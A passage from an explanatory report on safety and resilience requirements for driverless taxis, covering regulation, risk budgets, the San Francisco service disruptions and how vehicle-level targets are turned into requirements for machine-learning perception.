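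The careful driver is not well defined either. People describe this driver by behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather, rather than by a crash rate. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering the same approach for automated lane keeping, and its model is a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* describes a more exact method from UN Regulation 157, an earlier rule for motorway driving. This method uses models of a driver to separate preventable collisions from unpreventable ones.

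The UK government argues that if each vehicle behaves like a careful driver, the fleet will be as safe as careful drivers. This inference is weaker for learned components than for people. A person who notices every pedestrian during a driving test will very probably notice the next one, but a detector could pass the same test and still miss one pedestrian in a thousand, for reasons no examiner would think to look for.

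Both human benchmarks can hide who gets hurt. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022), the safety engineer Philip Koopman objects that a better average may conceal a transfer of risk to vulnerable people. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 7 car occupants and 3 pedestrians a year, and the automated taxi fleet that replaces them kills 2 car occupants and 5 pedestrians. Total deaths fall by 30%, from 10 to 7, but pedestrian deaths rise by two-thirds, and the pedestrians never chose to ride in the taxis. Koopman also argues that a good fleet average should not excuse a car that runs a red light, just as years of safe driving would not excuse a human driver in court.

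Koopman's alternative keeps the average but also requires that no group bear unreasonable risk and that the car not drive negligently. Banning the fleet in this example would lead to three more deaths a year, but the operator can usually reduce the risk without a ban, by lowering speeds near crossings or keeping the taxis out of certain streets until the detector improves. A limit for each group gives the operator a reason to do so. The main drawback is that it takes longer to show that any one limit holds, because deaths are already rare and dividing them among pedestrians, cyclists, children and wheelchair users leaves very few in each group.

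### What the law demands in late 2026

The EU regulation, which is in force, requires the manufacturer to define acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, taking into account accident data, the performance of careful human drivers and the state of the art. Alongside these statistical criteria, it sets fixed tests that the car must pass however good its average performance is. For example, at speeds up to 60 km/h in town or country, the car must avoid hitting a pedestrian in plain view who crosses at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the car must cut its impact speed by at least 20 km/h.

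Approval is still limited. According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), the small-series scheme allows at most 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year, so an operator would need three years to register 4,000 identical taxis. This amendment prepared for the cap to be lifted, starting with automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. In June, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026) allowed approval in unlimited numbers for valet parking, but not for taxis.

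The UN's rules for driverless vehicles have not yet taken effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the UN's vehicle forum adopted them in June. There are two texts because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified these countries of the draft on 30 July, and it becomes law unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. The other text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is a model that countries must write into their own rules before it takes effect there.

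The UN regulation, as quoted in the UK consultation, requires safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". It sets few pass/fail thresholds. According to the forum's session reports, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests. A proposal for the accompanying guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have manufacturers explain how they apply the careful-driver concept, without presuming that any approach is better than another. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same requirement with different targets. Delegates were still revising the guidance in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

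Under the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), a vehicle passes the "self-driving test" if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. The government must write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent drivers and to improve road safety in Great Britain overall. The Act combines two of the benchmarks, although neither protects a particular group. The minister cannot authorise any vehicle under the Act until the principles take effect. The consultation on ten draft principles closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The government expects to put the final version before Parliament in 2027, according to its *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026).

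The United States has long relied on manufacturers to certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards. The federal regulator mostly acts afterwards, through recalls of vehicles whose defects create unreasonable risk, such as Waymo's. States decide who may run driverless cars on their roads, as California did with its freeway ban. A company whose vehicles meet the existing standards therefore does not need federal agreement on its acceptance criteria before it carries passengers. The UN model regulation could change that. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the regulation emphasises a safety case over any single performance figure. In January the American delegate said that the United States intended to publish the draft for public comment. Publication would not bind any manufacturer.

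### Where the law already requires a stop

The EU regulation requires the car to stop in a minimal risk condition when it reaches the boundary of its ODD or when a failure prevents it from performing the driving task, and to aim to do so after a crash. The car should brake at no more than 4 m/s² unless the failure is severe, and stop in the safest possible place given the traffic and the road.

For a lesser fault, the car need only "respond safely", which allows a degraded mode. The muddy taxi could continue at 30 km/h if it can still perform the whole driving task. But if its manufacturer had written "all roof sensors working" into the ODD, losing one would take the taxi outside its ODD, and it would have to stop. A manufacturer that wants a degraded mode must therefore describe it in the ODD before approval. Under the valet-parking rules, a car that seems to have left its permitted area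 only because of a brief positioning error may similarly carry on once it has confirmed its position.

The regulation also allows the car to leave the minimal risk condition only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause has gone. This prevents the car from setting off too early but sets no deadline for moving again. The taxis that stood at an intersection for 50 minutes would not have broken this rule by waiting.

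The UN text has a similar gap. It requires manufacturers to report when a car needed to reach a "mitigated risk condition" and failed to. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a drafting proposal from April, points out that the text does not require a report when the car reaches this condition but stops in an unsafe place. A stop in a live lane could therefore go unreported under that heading.

British law specifies the outcome rather than the manoeuvre. If a vehicle can ask a person to take over, the government must set requirements designed to ensure that the vehicle deals safely with a failure to respond. The Act also comes closer than the EU regulation to a duty of resilience. If the government sets up a licensing scheme for operators of driverless services, it must aim to give those operators general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during a journey. The scheme could include a time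 limit for rescuing passengers, but the Act does not set one.

### Dividing a risk budget

Suppose an operator runs 4,000 taxis for 10 hours a day and accepts 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per vehicle-hour, where a dangerous failure is any breach of the crossing goal. The fleet drives 4,000 × 10 × 365 = 14.6 million hours a year, so the operator should expect:

14,600,000 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 0.15 failures a year

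At the operator's target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, its fleet would have about one failure every seven years. At the EU's indicative 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, the same fleet would kill about 1.5 people a year. The operator's target is more than ten times as strict, because it also counts failures that kill no one. The number of failures the public sees also depends on the size of the fleet. With 100,000 taxis, the operator's target would allow 3.7 failures a year.

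ISO 26262 uses a figure of this size for random hardware faults that could violate an ASIL D goal. The operator in the example is more ambitious and applies it to every cause, including a detector's mistakes. An illustrative division might be:

| Part of the system | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| Perception | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Prediction and planning | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Computers, power and wiring | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
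| Steering and brakes | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reserve | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |

Adding the shares overstates the risk when one cause disables two parts at once, because the sum counts that event twice. But the sum also assumes that every dangerous event begins with some part exceeding its own limits, so it leaves out events that begin in other ways. Burton and McDermid use the term "systemic failure" for harm that arises from interactions between components or with their surroundings. For example, a detector may report a pedestrian late but within its limit, and the planner may then take the longest time it is allowed, so that the car stops too late even though both parts met their requirements. The reserve is partly for such cases, although nobody can calculate how large it should be.

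The independence assumption enters when engineers use two sensors to meet one share. Say each taxi has to brake for 10 pedestrians an hour. To stay within 4 × 10⁻⁹, perception may miss a pedestrian for the whole approach only 4 times in 10 billion. No one could demonstrate that for a single detector by test driving. But if a camera and a lidar (a laser scanner) each miss one pedestrian in 50,000, and their misses are independent, the chance that both miss the same person is:

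(2 × 10⁻⁵) × (2 × 10⁻⁵) = 4 × 10⁻¹⁰

This meets the budget exactly. Suppose that heavy rain or a dark, wet coat affects both sensors, so that the lidar also misses 1% of the pedestrians the camera misses. The chance that both miss a pedestrian rises to 2 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.01 = 2 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times the budget. Across the fleet, that is 29 missed pedestrians a year instead of one every 17 years, even though each sensor, tested alone, performs as well as before. Engineers therefore need a requirement for how often the lidar detects pedestrians the camera has missed, and test data from those cases.

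## Finding disruptions and turning them into resilience requirements

Engineers could account for rain that affects both sensors in the risk budget only because they had thought of rain. Resilience requirements depend on the same foresight, but they must also cover events whose main effect is to stop the service. San Francisco's driverless taxis encountered three such events within a year.

### Three disruptions in San Francisco

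On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune (2025), and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a taxi may first request confirmation from a remote assistant. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but their requests came in a "concentrated spike", and the backlog left some taxis waiting in already jammed streets. Waymo paused the service, directed its taxis to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

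City officials gave a harsher account at a hearing in March 2026. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that more than 1,500 taxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. The Voice of San Francisco instead reports "almost 1,600 stoppages". One taxi can stop several times, so fewer taxis may have been involved. SFCTA also reports that people had to retrieve taxis by hand at least 63 times. At least three taxis hindered the emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and emergency staff once waited 53 minutes on hold.

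Koopman told Fortune that this was a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. The two are hard to separate, because the software generated the requests that the staff could not answer in time. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution during its early deployment. They had worked in smaller power cuts, but the fleet then grew too large for them.

The second disruption was the holiday gridlock on 4 July 2026, which drained some taxis' batteries. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) describes dozens of taxis stranded after a fireworks display in the Presidio, a park beside the Golden Gate Bridge. The bridge's closure added to the traffic from the departing crowds, and many people lost phone service. Koopman pointed out that a taxi with no connection cannot ask for help. He also said there were a few dozen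 remote assistants, too few to free 100 taxis at once.

On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded several parts of the city. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a taxi that stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few passable lanes. Elsewhere in the city, a passenger reported spending an hour and a half in a taxi that pulled over about ten times, and said he could no longer reach customer support. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, and that it paused the service at about 11 a.m. *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that Waymo agreed to pause the service before the next storm, five days later.

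*System Resilience*, an article by Brtis, Cureton and colleagues in an online handbook for systems engineers, lists three basic aims of resilience: avoiding, withstanding and recovering from adversity. The pause on 23 November was an example of avoidance. It kept taxis out of flooded streets but stopped all service, so it only makes sense if forecasts are good and storms are rare.

### Classes of disruption

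The same article distinguishes adversities that arise inside a system from those in its surroundings, and malicious ones from accidental ones. The table applies these distinctions to a taxi service, with real and invented examples.

| Part affected | Inside the system | In the surroundings | Deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | A camera fails, or an update makes the detector worse at night | Fog, low sun, a new type of scooter | Someone puts tape on a stop sign |
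| Planning | The computer overheats and slows down, or the map is out of date | A flooded lane, a dark traffic light, a police line | Someone stands in front of the taxi to trap it |
| Fleet | A faulty update reaches every taxi, or a depot's chargers fail | A power cut, a storm, a crowd | An attacker blocks the link to the remote assistants |

Engineers who work through the table one cell at a time will miss disruptions that occur together. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the December power cut disabled both traffic lights and mobile phone networks. Suppose traffic lights fail on a large scale on one day in 1,000, and the phone network does so on one day in 500. If these failures were independent, they would coincide on one day in 500,000, or about once in 1,400 years. But both systems need electricity, so they can fail from a common cause,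 like a camera and a lidar in heavy rain. If the phone network also fails in half of all large traffic-light failures, the two coincide on one day in 2,000, or about once in five and a half years.

Disruptions can also be correlated across vehicles. A thousand taxis running the same trained model are likely to hesitate in the same circumstances, such as at dark traffic lights, so one weakness can appear all over the city within minutes. Human drivers at those lights will make different mistakes, and most will get through. The taxis also share remote assistants, chargers and tow trucks, and an operator usually has only enough of these for an ordinary day.

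### Starting from hazards and threats

In 2026, Mpidi Bita's group at the research institute Fraunhofer IEM turned its resilience graph into a procedure for writing requirements. It has five steps:

1. Engineers carry out the usual analyses of hazards, under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and of cyberattacks, under ISO/SAE 21434.
2. They select the scenarios with the highest risk. For an attack, this depends on how feasible it is and how much damage it would do.
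3. They assume that the protective measures have failed and plot what happens next on the resilience graph, in order of time.
4. They look for gaps in detection, degradation, mitigation and recovery, and write a resilience goal for each gap.
5. They rewrite each goal as a requirement in a standard form and assign it to a component.

The third step differs most from ordinary security work, which concentrates on preventing attacks. The group demonstrates it on the Jeep that Miller and Valasek took over remotely. The car's infotainment system accepted connections from the mobile network without authentication, and a gateway connected it to the steering, brakes and engine. On the graph, the attacker gets in, sends false commands, disables the brakes and runs the engine at full power, and the car crashes. The car could not detect any of this, so none of the later phases could follow.

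The first goal is therefore to detect unauthorised access and unusual control commands. For mitigation, the gateway must isolate the critical controls from outside networks. It cannot shut down all communication inside the car, because the brakes and steering use it too. Because a hasty recovery could let the attacker back in, the car must first confirm that the attack is over, for example by checking the digital signature of its software, and then reconnect its interfaces one at a time.

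The group left several things for later work, including how to resolve conflicts between goals. For example, a security engineer may want to shut down a system that a resilience engineer wants to keep running. The analysis is also purely qualitative, so figures such as the maximum detection time have to come from a later phase. Its fallback is a human driver who takes manual control and stops the car, but in a driverless taxi the system would have to do that itself.

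The procedure is also limited to disruptions that the earlier analyses have found and ranked highly. An ordinary hazard analysis considers one vehicle at a time, and a single taxi waiting at a dark traffic light on a slow street is not very dangerous. Engineers would probably give it a low rating and not analyze it further, even though 1,500 such stops delayed an ambulance.

### Starting from the service

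The TIGARS project worked in the opposite direction. Bloomfield and colleagues start from IEC 62853, a 2018 standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission on the dependability of "open systems", whose boundaries and surroundings keep changing and which nobody fully controls. The standard groups the necessary work into four process views:

- **Consensus building** establishes what everyone involved expects of the system.
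- **Accountability achievement** settles in advance who owes what to whom if the system breaks that agreement.
- **Failure response** prepares for failures and makes sure that people learn from them.
- **Change accommodation** keeps the system fit for its purpose as needs and surroundings change.

TIGARS used only the failure response view. The team used the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) to model how the parts of a service depend on each other. Each box in a FRAM model is a function that somebody or something performs, with inputs and outputs. A function may also have resources it needs, conditions that must hold before it starts, and controls that govern it. The method suits failures in which nothing breaks, but small, everyday variations in the functions combine to produce an unwanted result.

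An invented FRAM model of the power cut shows how this works. One function is "answer a taxi's request". Its input is the request, its resource is a free assistant, its precondition is a working phone connection, and its control is the rule for when taxis should ask. A second function, "cross a dark intersection", produces the requests. On a normal day, the number of requests varies harmlessly. In a power cut, it rises sharply and the phone connection may fail, even though every function still works as designed. An engineer who draws the model can see that all the taxis depend on the same few assistants.

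The TIGARS procedure has seven steps:

1. Engineers study the outcomes that the standard asks for.
2. They rewrite these outcomes as requirements for their own service, covering matters such as downtime and the damage to avoid.
3. They check each requirement against the current specification of the service and record the evidence in a tree diagram of goals.
4. They judge whether the service achieves each outcome or has a good reason for not doing so yet.
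5. If it does, they proceed to development and keep monitoring the requirements once the service is running.
6. If a requirement turns out to be incomplete or unsuitable, they revise it and check again.
7. If the service falls short, they change its specification and check again.

The team tried this on a fictional delivery service. A sender puts a package in a driverless vehicle and orders the delivery by smartphone, and the recipient collects it from the parked vehicle. If the vehicle breaks down, the operator tries to restart its system and, if that fails, sends another vehicle. The first specification had eight main items, most of them about deliveries that go well. Working through the loop added more than 20. One derived requirement was that the operator must resume the delivery or compensate the user after a stoppage.

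The service still could not meet every goal:

| Unmet or partly met goal | What was missing |
|---|---|
| Identify the key functions and how to protect them | A detailed hazard analysis of the service (the team had only brainstormed) |
| List the relevant faults and how to treat them | Hazard analysis of the vehicle as well, as in ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 |
| Respond flexibly to failures | Experience from the running service |
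| Keep the public's trust | Experience from the running service |
| Give everyone involved the information they need | The accountability and change views, which the team had not applied |

The second row suggests that engineers can combine the two procedures by starting from the service, as TIGARS recommends, to find shared resources and obligations to users, and then using the Fraunhofer method to find disruptions inside the vehicle. Both trials are limited as evidence because one used a fictional service, the other used an attack whose course was already public, and in each case the researchers tested their own method. Neither trial shows whether engineers would find a disruption that nobody had described to them.

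### A template for resilience requirements

The Fraunhofer group writes its requirements in what it calls the INCOSE template, after the International Council on Systems Engineering. The template comes from three engineers at MITRE, a US research organisation, who presented it at the council's 2021 symposium. Brtis, McEvilley and Pennock (2021), in *Patterns for Resilience Requirements*, derived its fields from a definition of resilience as the ability to provide required capability when facing adversity. They also examined existing requirements for nuclear reactors, aircraft, a hospital's power supply and the space station's lifeboat. The hospital example shows what goes in each field:

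| Field | What it states | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| System | What has to cope | A hospital, in particular its power supply for life support |
| Adversity | The event that threatens it | Bad weather |
| Stress | The direct effect on the system | Loss of good-quality mains power |
| Capability | What the system must still provide | Backup power of normal quality |
| Timeframe | The period the scenario covers | Up to 72 hours |
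| Constraints | The conditions that apply meanwhile | No maintenance and no outside supplies |
| Target | The value to achieve | 300 milliseconds |
| Metric | The quantity to measure | Time until all life-support circuits have power |

Adversity and stress have separate fields because one stress can have many causes. A storm, a fire and a sabotaged cable can all cut the mains power, and the generator has to respond the same way each time. Describing the stress well therefore also helps with disruptions beyond the design basis. ISO/IEC (2024), a draft of the systems resilience standard ISO/IEC 9837, makes the same distinction between an adversity, which may act indirectly, and a stress, which acts directly. ISO/IEC (2026) is the published standard.

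The resilience metric often measures something different from the capability itself. Engineers describe the quality of electricity by its voltage and frequency, but the hospital's resilience depends on how long the power is out. *System Resilience* also lists the longest outage and the greatest loss of capability as possible metrics.

In the full version of the template, the values in most fields can change over time. For example, requests for help might climb during the first hour of a power cut and then fall. One scenario can also contain several adversities. Brtis and colleagues also recommend recording how other systems are affected if this one misses its target. Anyone filling in that entry for a taxi service would have had to consider ambulances.

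The template has no field for detection, although detection is the first phase of the resilience graph. *Secure Cyber Resilient Engineering* (McDermott, Beling and Clifford, 2025) presents later templates that also specify the time to detect a problem and the roles of people. Engineers who use the 2021 version can write a separate requirement with detection time as its metric.

### Dark traffic lights in the template

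To fill in the stress field, engineers need to estimate how many requests a power cut would cause. Waymo has not published the figures they need. According to SFCTA, Waymo declined at the March hearing to disclose the ratio of remote operators to taxis or how long the stalled taxis had obstructed traffic. The numbers in the following example are therefore illustrative.

An operator has 1,000 taxis and 20 remote assistants on duty. On a normal day, each taxi asks for help once every five hours, which makes 200 requests an hour. An assistant needs one minute per request, so the team can handle 1,200 an hour, six times the normal load. In a power cut, each taxi reaches a dark traffic light every five minutes and asks for confirmation at one light in five. That is 2.4 requests per taxi per hour:

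1,000 × 2.4 = 2,400 requests an hour

This is twice what the team can handle, so a queue forms. Taxis in the queue send no new requests, so the queue stops growing when only 500 taxis are still moving, because these make 500 × 2.4 = 1,200 requests an hour, as many as the team can answer. The other 500 stand still, and each waits 500 ÷ 1,200 of an hour, or 25 minutes. This calculation ignores that the standing taxis would also worsen the traffic.

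The completed template might look like this:

| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| System | The whole taxi service: 1,000 taxis, 20 remote assistants and the depots |
| Adversity | A power cut across a third of the city that also disables part of the phone network |
| Stress | 400 dark traffic lights, 2,400 requests for help an hour, and one taxi in ten unable to reach an assistant |
| Capability | Crossing dark intersections or leaving the traffic lanes |
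| Timeframe | The first 6 hours after the lights fail |
| Constraints | All safety requirements still apply, and police and firefighters move no taxis |
| Target | At most 2 minutes for 99% of stops, and at most 10 minutes for all of them |
| Metric | Time that a taxi stands in a traffic lane because it is waiting for help |

The operator's service would fail with waits of 25 minutes. The requirement doesn't specify how to fix this. Doubling the number of assistants to 40 would only just match the demand, leaving no margin for a busy minute. Sending half the taxis to park as soon as the lights fail would have about the same effect. If the taxis asked for help at only one in 20 dark lights, the load would fall to 600 requests an hour, half of what the existing team can handle.

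Waymo chose something like the last option. It said it was giving its taxis information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". But the confirmation checks were for safety, so an operator that reduces them needs evidence that the taxis choose correctly on their own. Reducing requests also doesn't help taxis that have lost their connection. Those taxis need a rule for what to do when no answer comes, such as turning into a side street and parking.

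### Common faults in resilience requirements

Three invented requirements for the same power cut look reasonable but would not have prevented the jam:

| Requirement | What would satisfy it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The service must continue as far as possible during a power cut. | Almost any outcome | A metric |
| A taxi that is unsure at a dark light must ask for help and wait for the answer. | A taxi that blocks the intersection for an hour | A time limit |
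| A taxi at a dark light must receive an answer within 30 seconds. | A test with one taxi and a free assistant | The rest of the fleet |

Without a metric, the operator could cite 7,000 successful crossings, the city could cite 1,500 stalled taxis, and both could claim that the record supported them. The TIGARS requirements have this fault too. Under one of them, the delivery service must continue "as much as possible", although the procedure requires engineers to specify uptime and downtime.

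A time limit on each stop can also fail to limit the total delay. In the November floods, the passenger's taxi pulled over about ten times in 90 minutes. If each stop lasted five minutes, every stop would have met a ten-minute limit while the passenger made little progress. A service therefore needs to limit the delay to the whole journey as well as the length of each stop.

The third fault is the hardest to notice because every vehicle passes its own test. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, thinks regulators need to control how operators use remote assistance. A rule on response time would repeat the fault unless it also specified how many taxis may call for assistance at the same time.

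Averages also hide simultaneous failures. For engineers who want a single metric, Brtis and colleagues suggest the expected availability of the required capability, averaged over all scenarios and weighted by their probability. Suppose that each of 1,000 taxis is out of action for nine hours a year. Availability is 99.9% whether the stoppages are spread over the year, so that two or three taxis need help on a typical day, or all 1,000 taxis block the streets at once. A requirement for the fleet should therefore also limit how many taxis may be stuck in traffic lanes at the same time.

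## Writing requirements for perception

The invented risk budget for the taxi fleet allows perception 4 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures an hour. Developers count a neural network's mistakes per image, so someone has to work out what rate of mistakes per image would keep dangerous failures within that hourly limit. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) does this for one driving function and includes enough of the figures for others to check the result.

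### From failures per hour to video frames

The function is automated lane centring, which keeps a car in the middle of its lane on a US highway. A network finds the lane markings in each camera image. A lane tracker then uses the markings to estimate how far the car is from the centre of the lane, and a controller steers the car. The car is 1.8 metres wide, the lane is 3.7 metres wide, and the speed is a constant 31 metres per second, or about 112 km/h.

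| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | Leave the safe drivable area with a probability of less than 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | Misjudge the car's sideways position by more than 0.66 m for at most 143 frames in a row, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Perception | Extrapolate the markings from earlier frames for at most 0.94 seconds |
| Lane detector | Report no markings for fewer than 94 frames in a row |
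| Trained model | Accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910 and precision above 0.995 |

A centred car has 0.95 metres of free lane on each side, so a position error of 0.66 metres still leaves it 0.29 metres from the line. The 94 frames last 0.94 seconds, which implies that the camera takes 100 frames a second. At that rate, the 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, in which the car travels 44 metres. A single bad frame does no harm, so the requirement limits the size and duration of an error together.

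In the last row, accuracy is the share of the model's decisions that are right. Recall is the share of real markings it finds, and precision is the share of its reported markings that are real. A model can do well on one and badly on another. For example, a model that reports a marking only when the paint is perfect will have high precision and low recall.

The York researchers also distinguish errors by their effect on steering. They consider it more dangerous to miss a marking, detect one that doesn't exist or place one too close to the car than to place one too far away. To avoid some false detections, they set a minimum marking length of 30 centimetres, which should exclude road debris and fragments of worn paint.

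### A sentence template for learned components

Engineers often write requirements in fixed sentence patterns. In one common pattern, the lane detector would have to tell the lane tracker where the markings are whenever they can be seen. A network that found the markings in 60% of frames would violate this requirement, but so would one that found them in 99.99%. The York template adds fields for the errors that engineers are willing to accept. Here is an invented example for pedestrians:

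| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Context | City streets by day, in dry weather, with all cameras working |
| Condition | A pedestrian is on or within 1 metre of a crossing, and the car is 15 to 50 metres away |
| Metric | Error in the pedestrian's reported position |
| Relation and acceptance criterion | At most 50 centimetres |
| Input number | In at least 4 of any 5 consecutive frames |
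| Probability of failure | At most 1 approach in 100,000 |
| Confidence | 95% |

The confidence field gives how uncertain engineers may be about the rest of the sentence, including the failure probability. The researchers leave its details for later work.

The context field refers to a partial operational domain, which is a subset of the ODD. Engineers first write performance requirements for one subset, such as sunny weather. They then add others, such as rain, that differ in at least one attribute, until the subsets together cover the whole ODD. Each requirement lists the subsets in which it applies. Engineers leave out attributes that don't affect the model, perhaps air temperature, but record that they did so. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) uses the same form and includes camera degradation among the conditions.

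This division makes it harder for good performance on sunny days to mask poor performance on rainy nights. However, merging the subsets can make coverage look better than it is. If engineers write requirements for sunny days, rainy days and clear nights, the merged list of attributes contains sun, rain, day and night, even though no subset contains a rainy night.

### Checking the error bound

To find the highest acceptable error rate, the York researchers assume that errors tend to persist. If the model is wrong in one frame, it is more likely to be wrong in the next, and they let this chance grow by 5% per frame. The chance of being wrong for 143 frames in a row must stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. They report that the error rate in the first frame, *p*, must therefore be below 0.027. Multiplying the chances for all 143 frames reproduces their figure:

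*p* × 1.05*p* × 1.05²*p* × … × 1.05¹⁴²*p* < 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

But if *p* is 0.027, the calculated chance of an error rises above 1 at the 76th frame and reaches about 27 at the last, although no probability can exceed 1. These values inflate the product, so *p* has to be very small to compensate. Capping each frame's chance at 1 raises the limit on *p* to 0.243, about nine times the published value.

Under the assumed growth, the published limit is therefore stricter than necessary. But the paper presents the 5% as an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. With growth of 10% per frame, the capped limit falls to 0.14, and with 2% it rises to 0.40. To use any of these limits, a developer would have to measure how errors persist in real video.

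The target of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ applies to one stretch of 143 frames, and an hour of driving contains about 2,500 such stretches. Taken literally, the target would allow 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ failures an hour, more than 300 times what the perception requirement permits. Correcting the units makes the target 2,500 times stricter but lowers the capped limit only from 0.24 to 0.19.

The required accuracy of 0.889 allows errors in 11.1% of frames, about four times the published limit of 2.7%. The researchers say they balanced the limit against the system's other safeguards and the results of offline validation, but they give no calculation. With the capped limit, 11.1% is acceptable without allowing for either. The threshold may therefore be defensible, but the published derivation does not support it.

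The accuracy requirement also has no practical effect, because any model that meets the recall and precision requirements will meet it too. A model that just meets those two misses 90 of every 1,000 real markings and reports about 5 that don't exist, so its accuracy is at least 0.905.

The recall requirement has a more serious problem. It is derived from the 2.7% limit on errors, but if every frame contains markings, as on a well-kept highway, a recall of 0.910 means errors in about 9% of frames. The two figures agree only if fewer than three frames in ten contain markings.

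For missing detections, the case study sets a limit of 0.798, the 94th root of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The detector could thus report nothing in almost 80% of frames, if errors are independent from frame to frame. By the same reasoning, it could be wrong in 86% of frames and still meet the target for 143 errors in a row. The case study therefore assumes persistent errors in one part and independent errors in another, for the same camera on the same road. Independence is the less plausible assumption, since worn paint can hide a marking for many frames.

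A final requirement limits the "average MSE" (mean squared error) of the detected markings to 0.66 metres, but MSE is measured in square metres. An MSE of 0.66 square metres corresponds to a typical error of 0.81 metres, which is more than the 0.66 metres allowed by the requirement one level up.

The method is still useful. The way it derives the model's requirements from the vehicle's is broadly sound, and because each step is written down, a reviewer can find the weak ones. But developers should not copy the thresholds into another project.

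### How long errors last

Engineers could write a requirement for the persistence of errors instead of assuming a growth rate. In a simple model, the detector is wrong in a given frame with probability *p*, and a wrong frame is followed by another with probability *q*. The chance of 143 wrong frames in a row is then *p* × *q*¹⁴². To keep it below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, a detector that is wrong in 10% of frames needs a *q* of at most 87.5%. Reducing the error rate tenfold, to 1%, raises this limit only to about 89%. If *q* were 99%, even a detector with a 1% error rate would have a chance of about 1 in 400 of being wrong in all 143 frames.

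Developers can measure *q* only on continuous video with labels in every frame. Many test sets consist of separate images, which show how often a detector fails but not for how long.

*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) more directly limits how long misses can persist. Its detector receives 30 images a second and must not miss a pedestrian in more than one frame out of five. Isolated misses are harmless because the next component ignores changes that last a single frame. The wording leaves unclear whether the limit applies to every five consecutive frames or to the average. The first reading rules out even two misses in a row. Under the second, a car at 60 km/h, which covers the last 50 metres before a crossing in 3 seconds (90 frames), could miss the pedestrian in 18 frames. If those frames were consecutive,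 the car would drive 10 metres without detecting the person.

A perception system needs to retain the history of an object's movement, even if it detects the object perfectly in every frame. In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) calls the crash one of the most notable examples of failures linked to safety requirements. The system had detected the woman, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, several seconds before the collision. But it kept changing its classification of her and discarded the history of her movement with each change, so it could not determine that she was walking into the car's path.

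Suppose a tracker needs one second of positions to estimate an object's speed. A person 7 metres to the side of the car's path walks towards it at 1.4 metres per second and reaches it in 5 seconds. With an intact history, the tracker can estimate the person's speed after 1 second, which leaves 4 seconds to brake. If the object's label changes every 0.8 seconds and each change clears the history, the tracker never obtains an estimate. It then treats the person as stationary until they are in front of the car, even though recall is 100% and every reported position is correct.

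Perception therefore needs a requirement that applies across frames, such as "When an object's label changes, the tracker must keep the object's previous positions and speed." Test engineers can check this by deliberately changing the labels of a moving object. A separate requirement could limit how often labels change, but the tracker should keep the history even if the classifier meets that limit.

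### Other routes from the vehicle to the model

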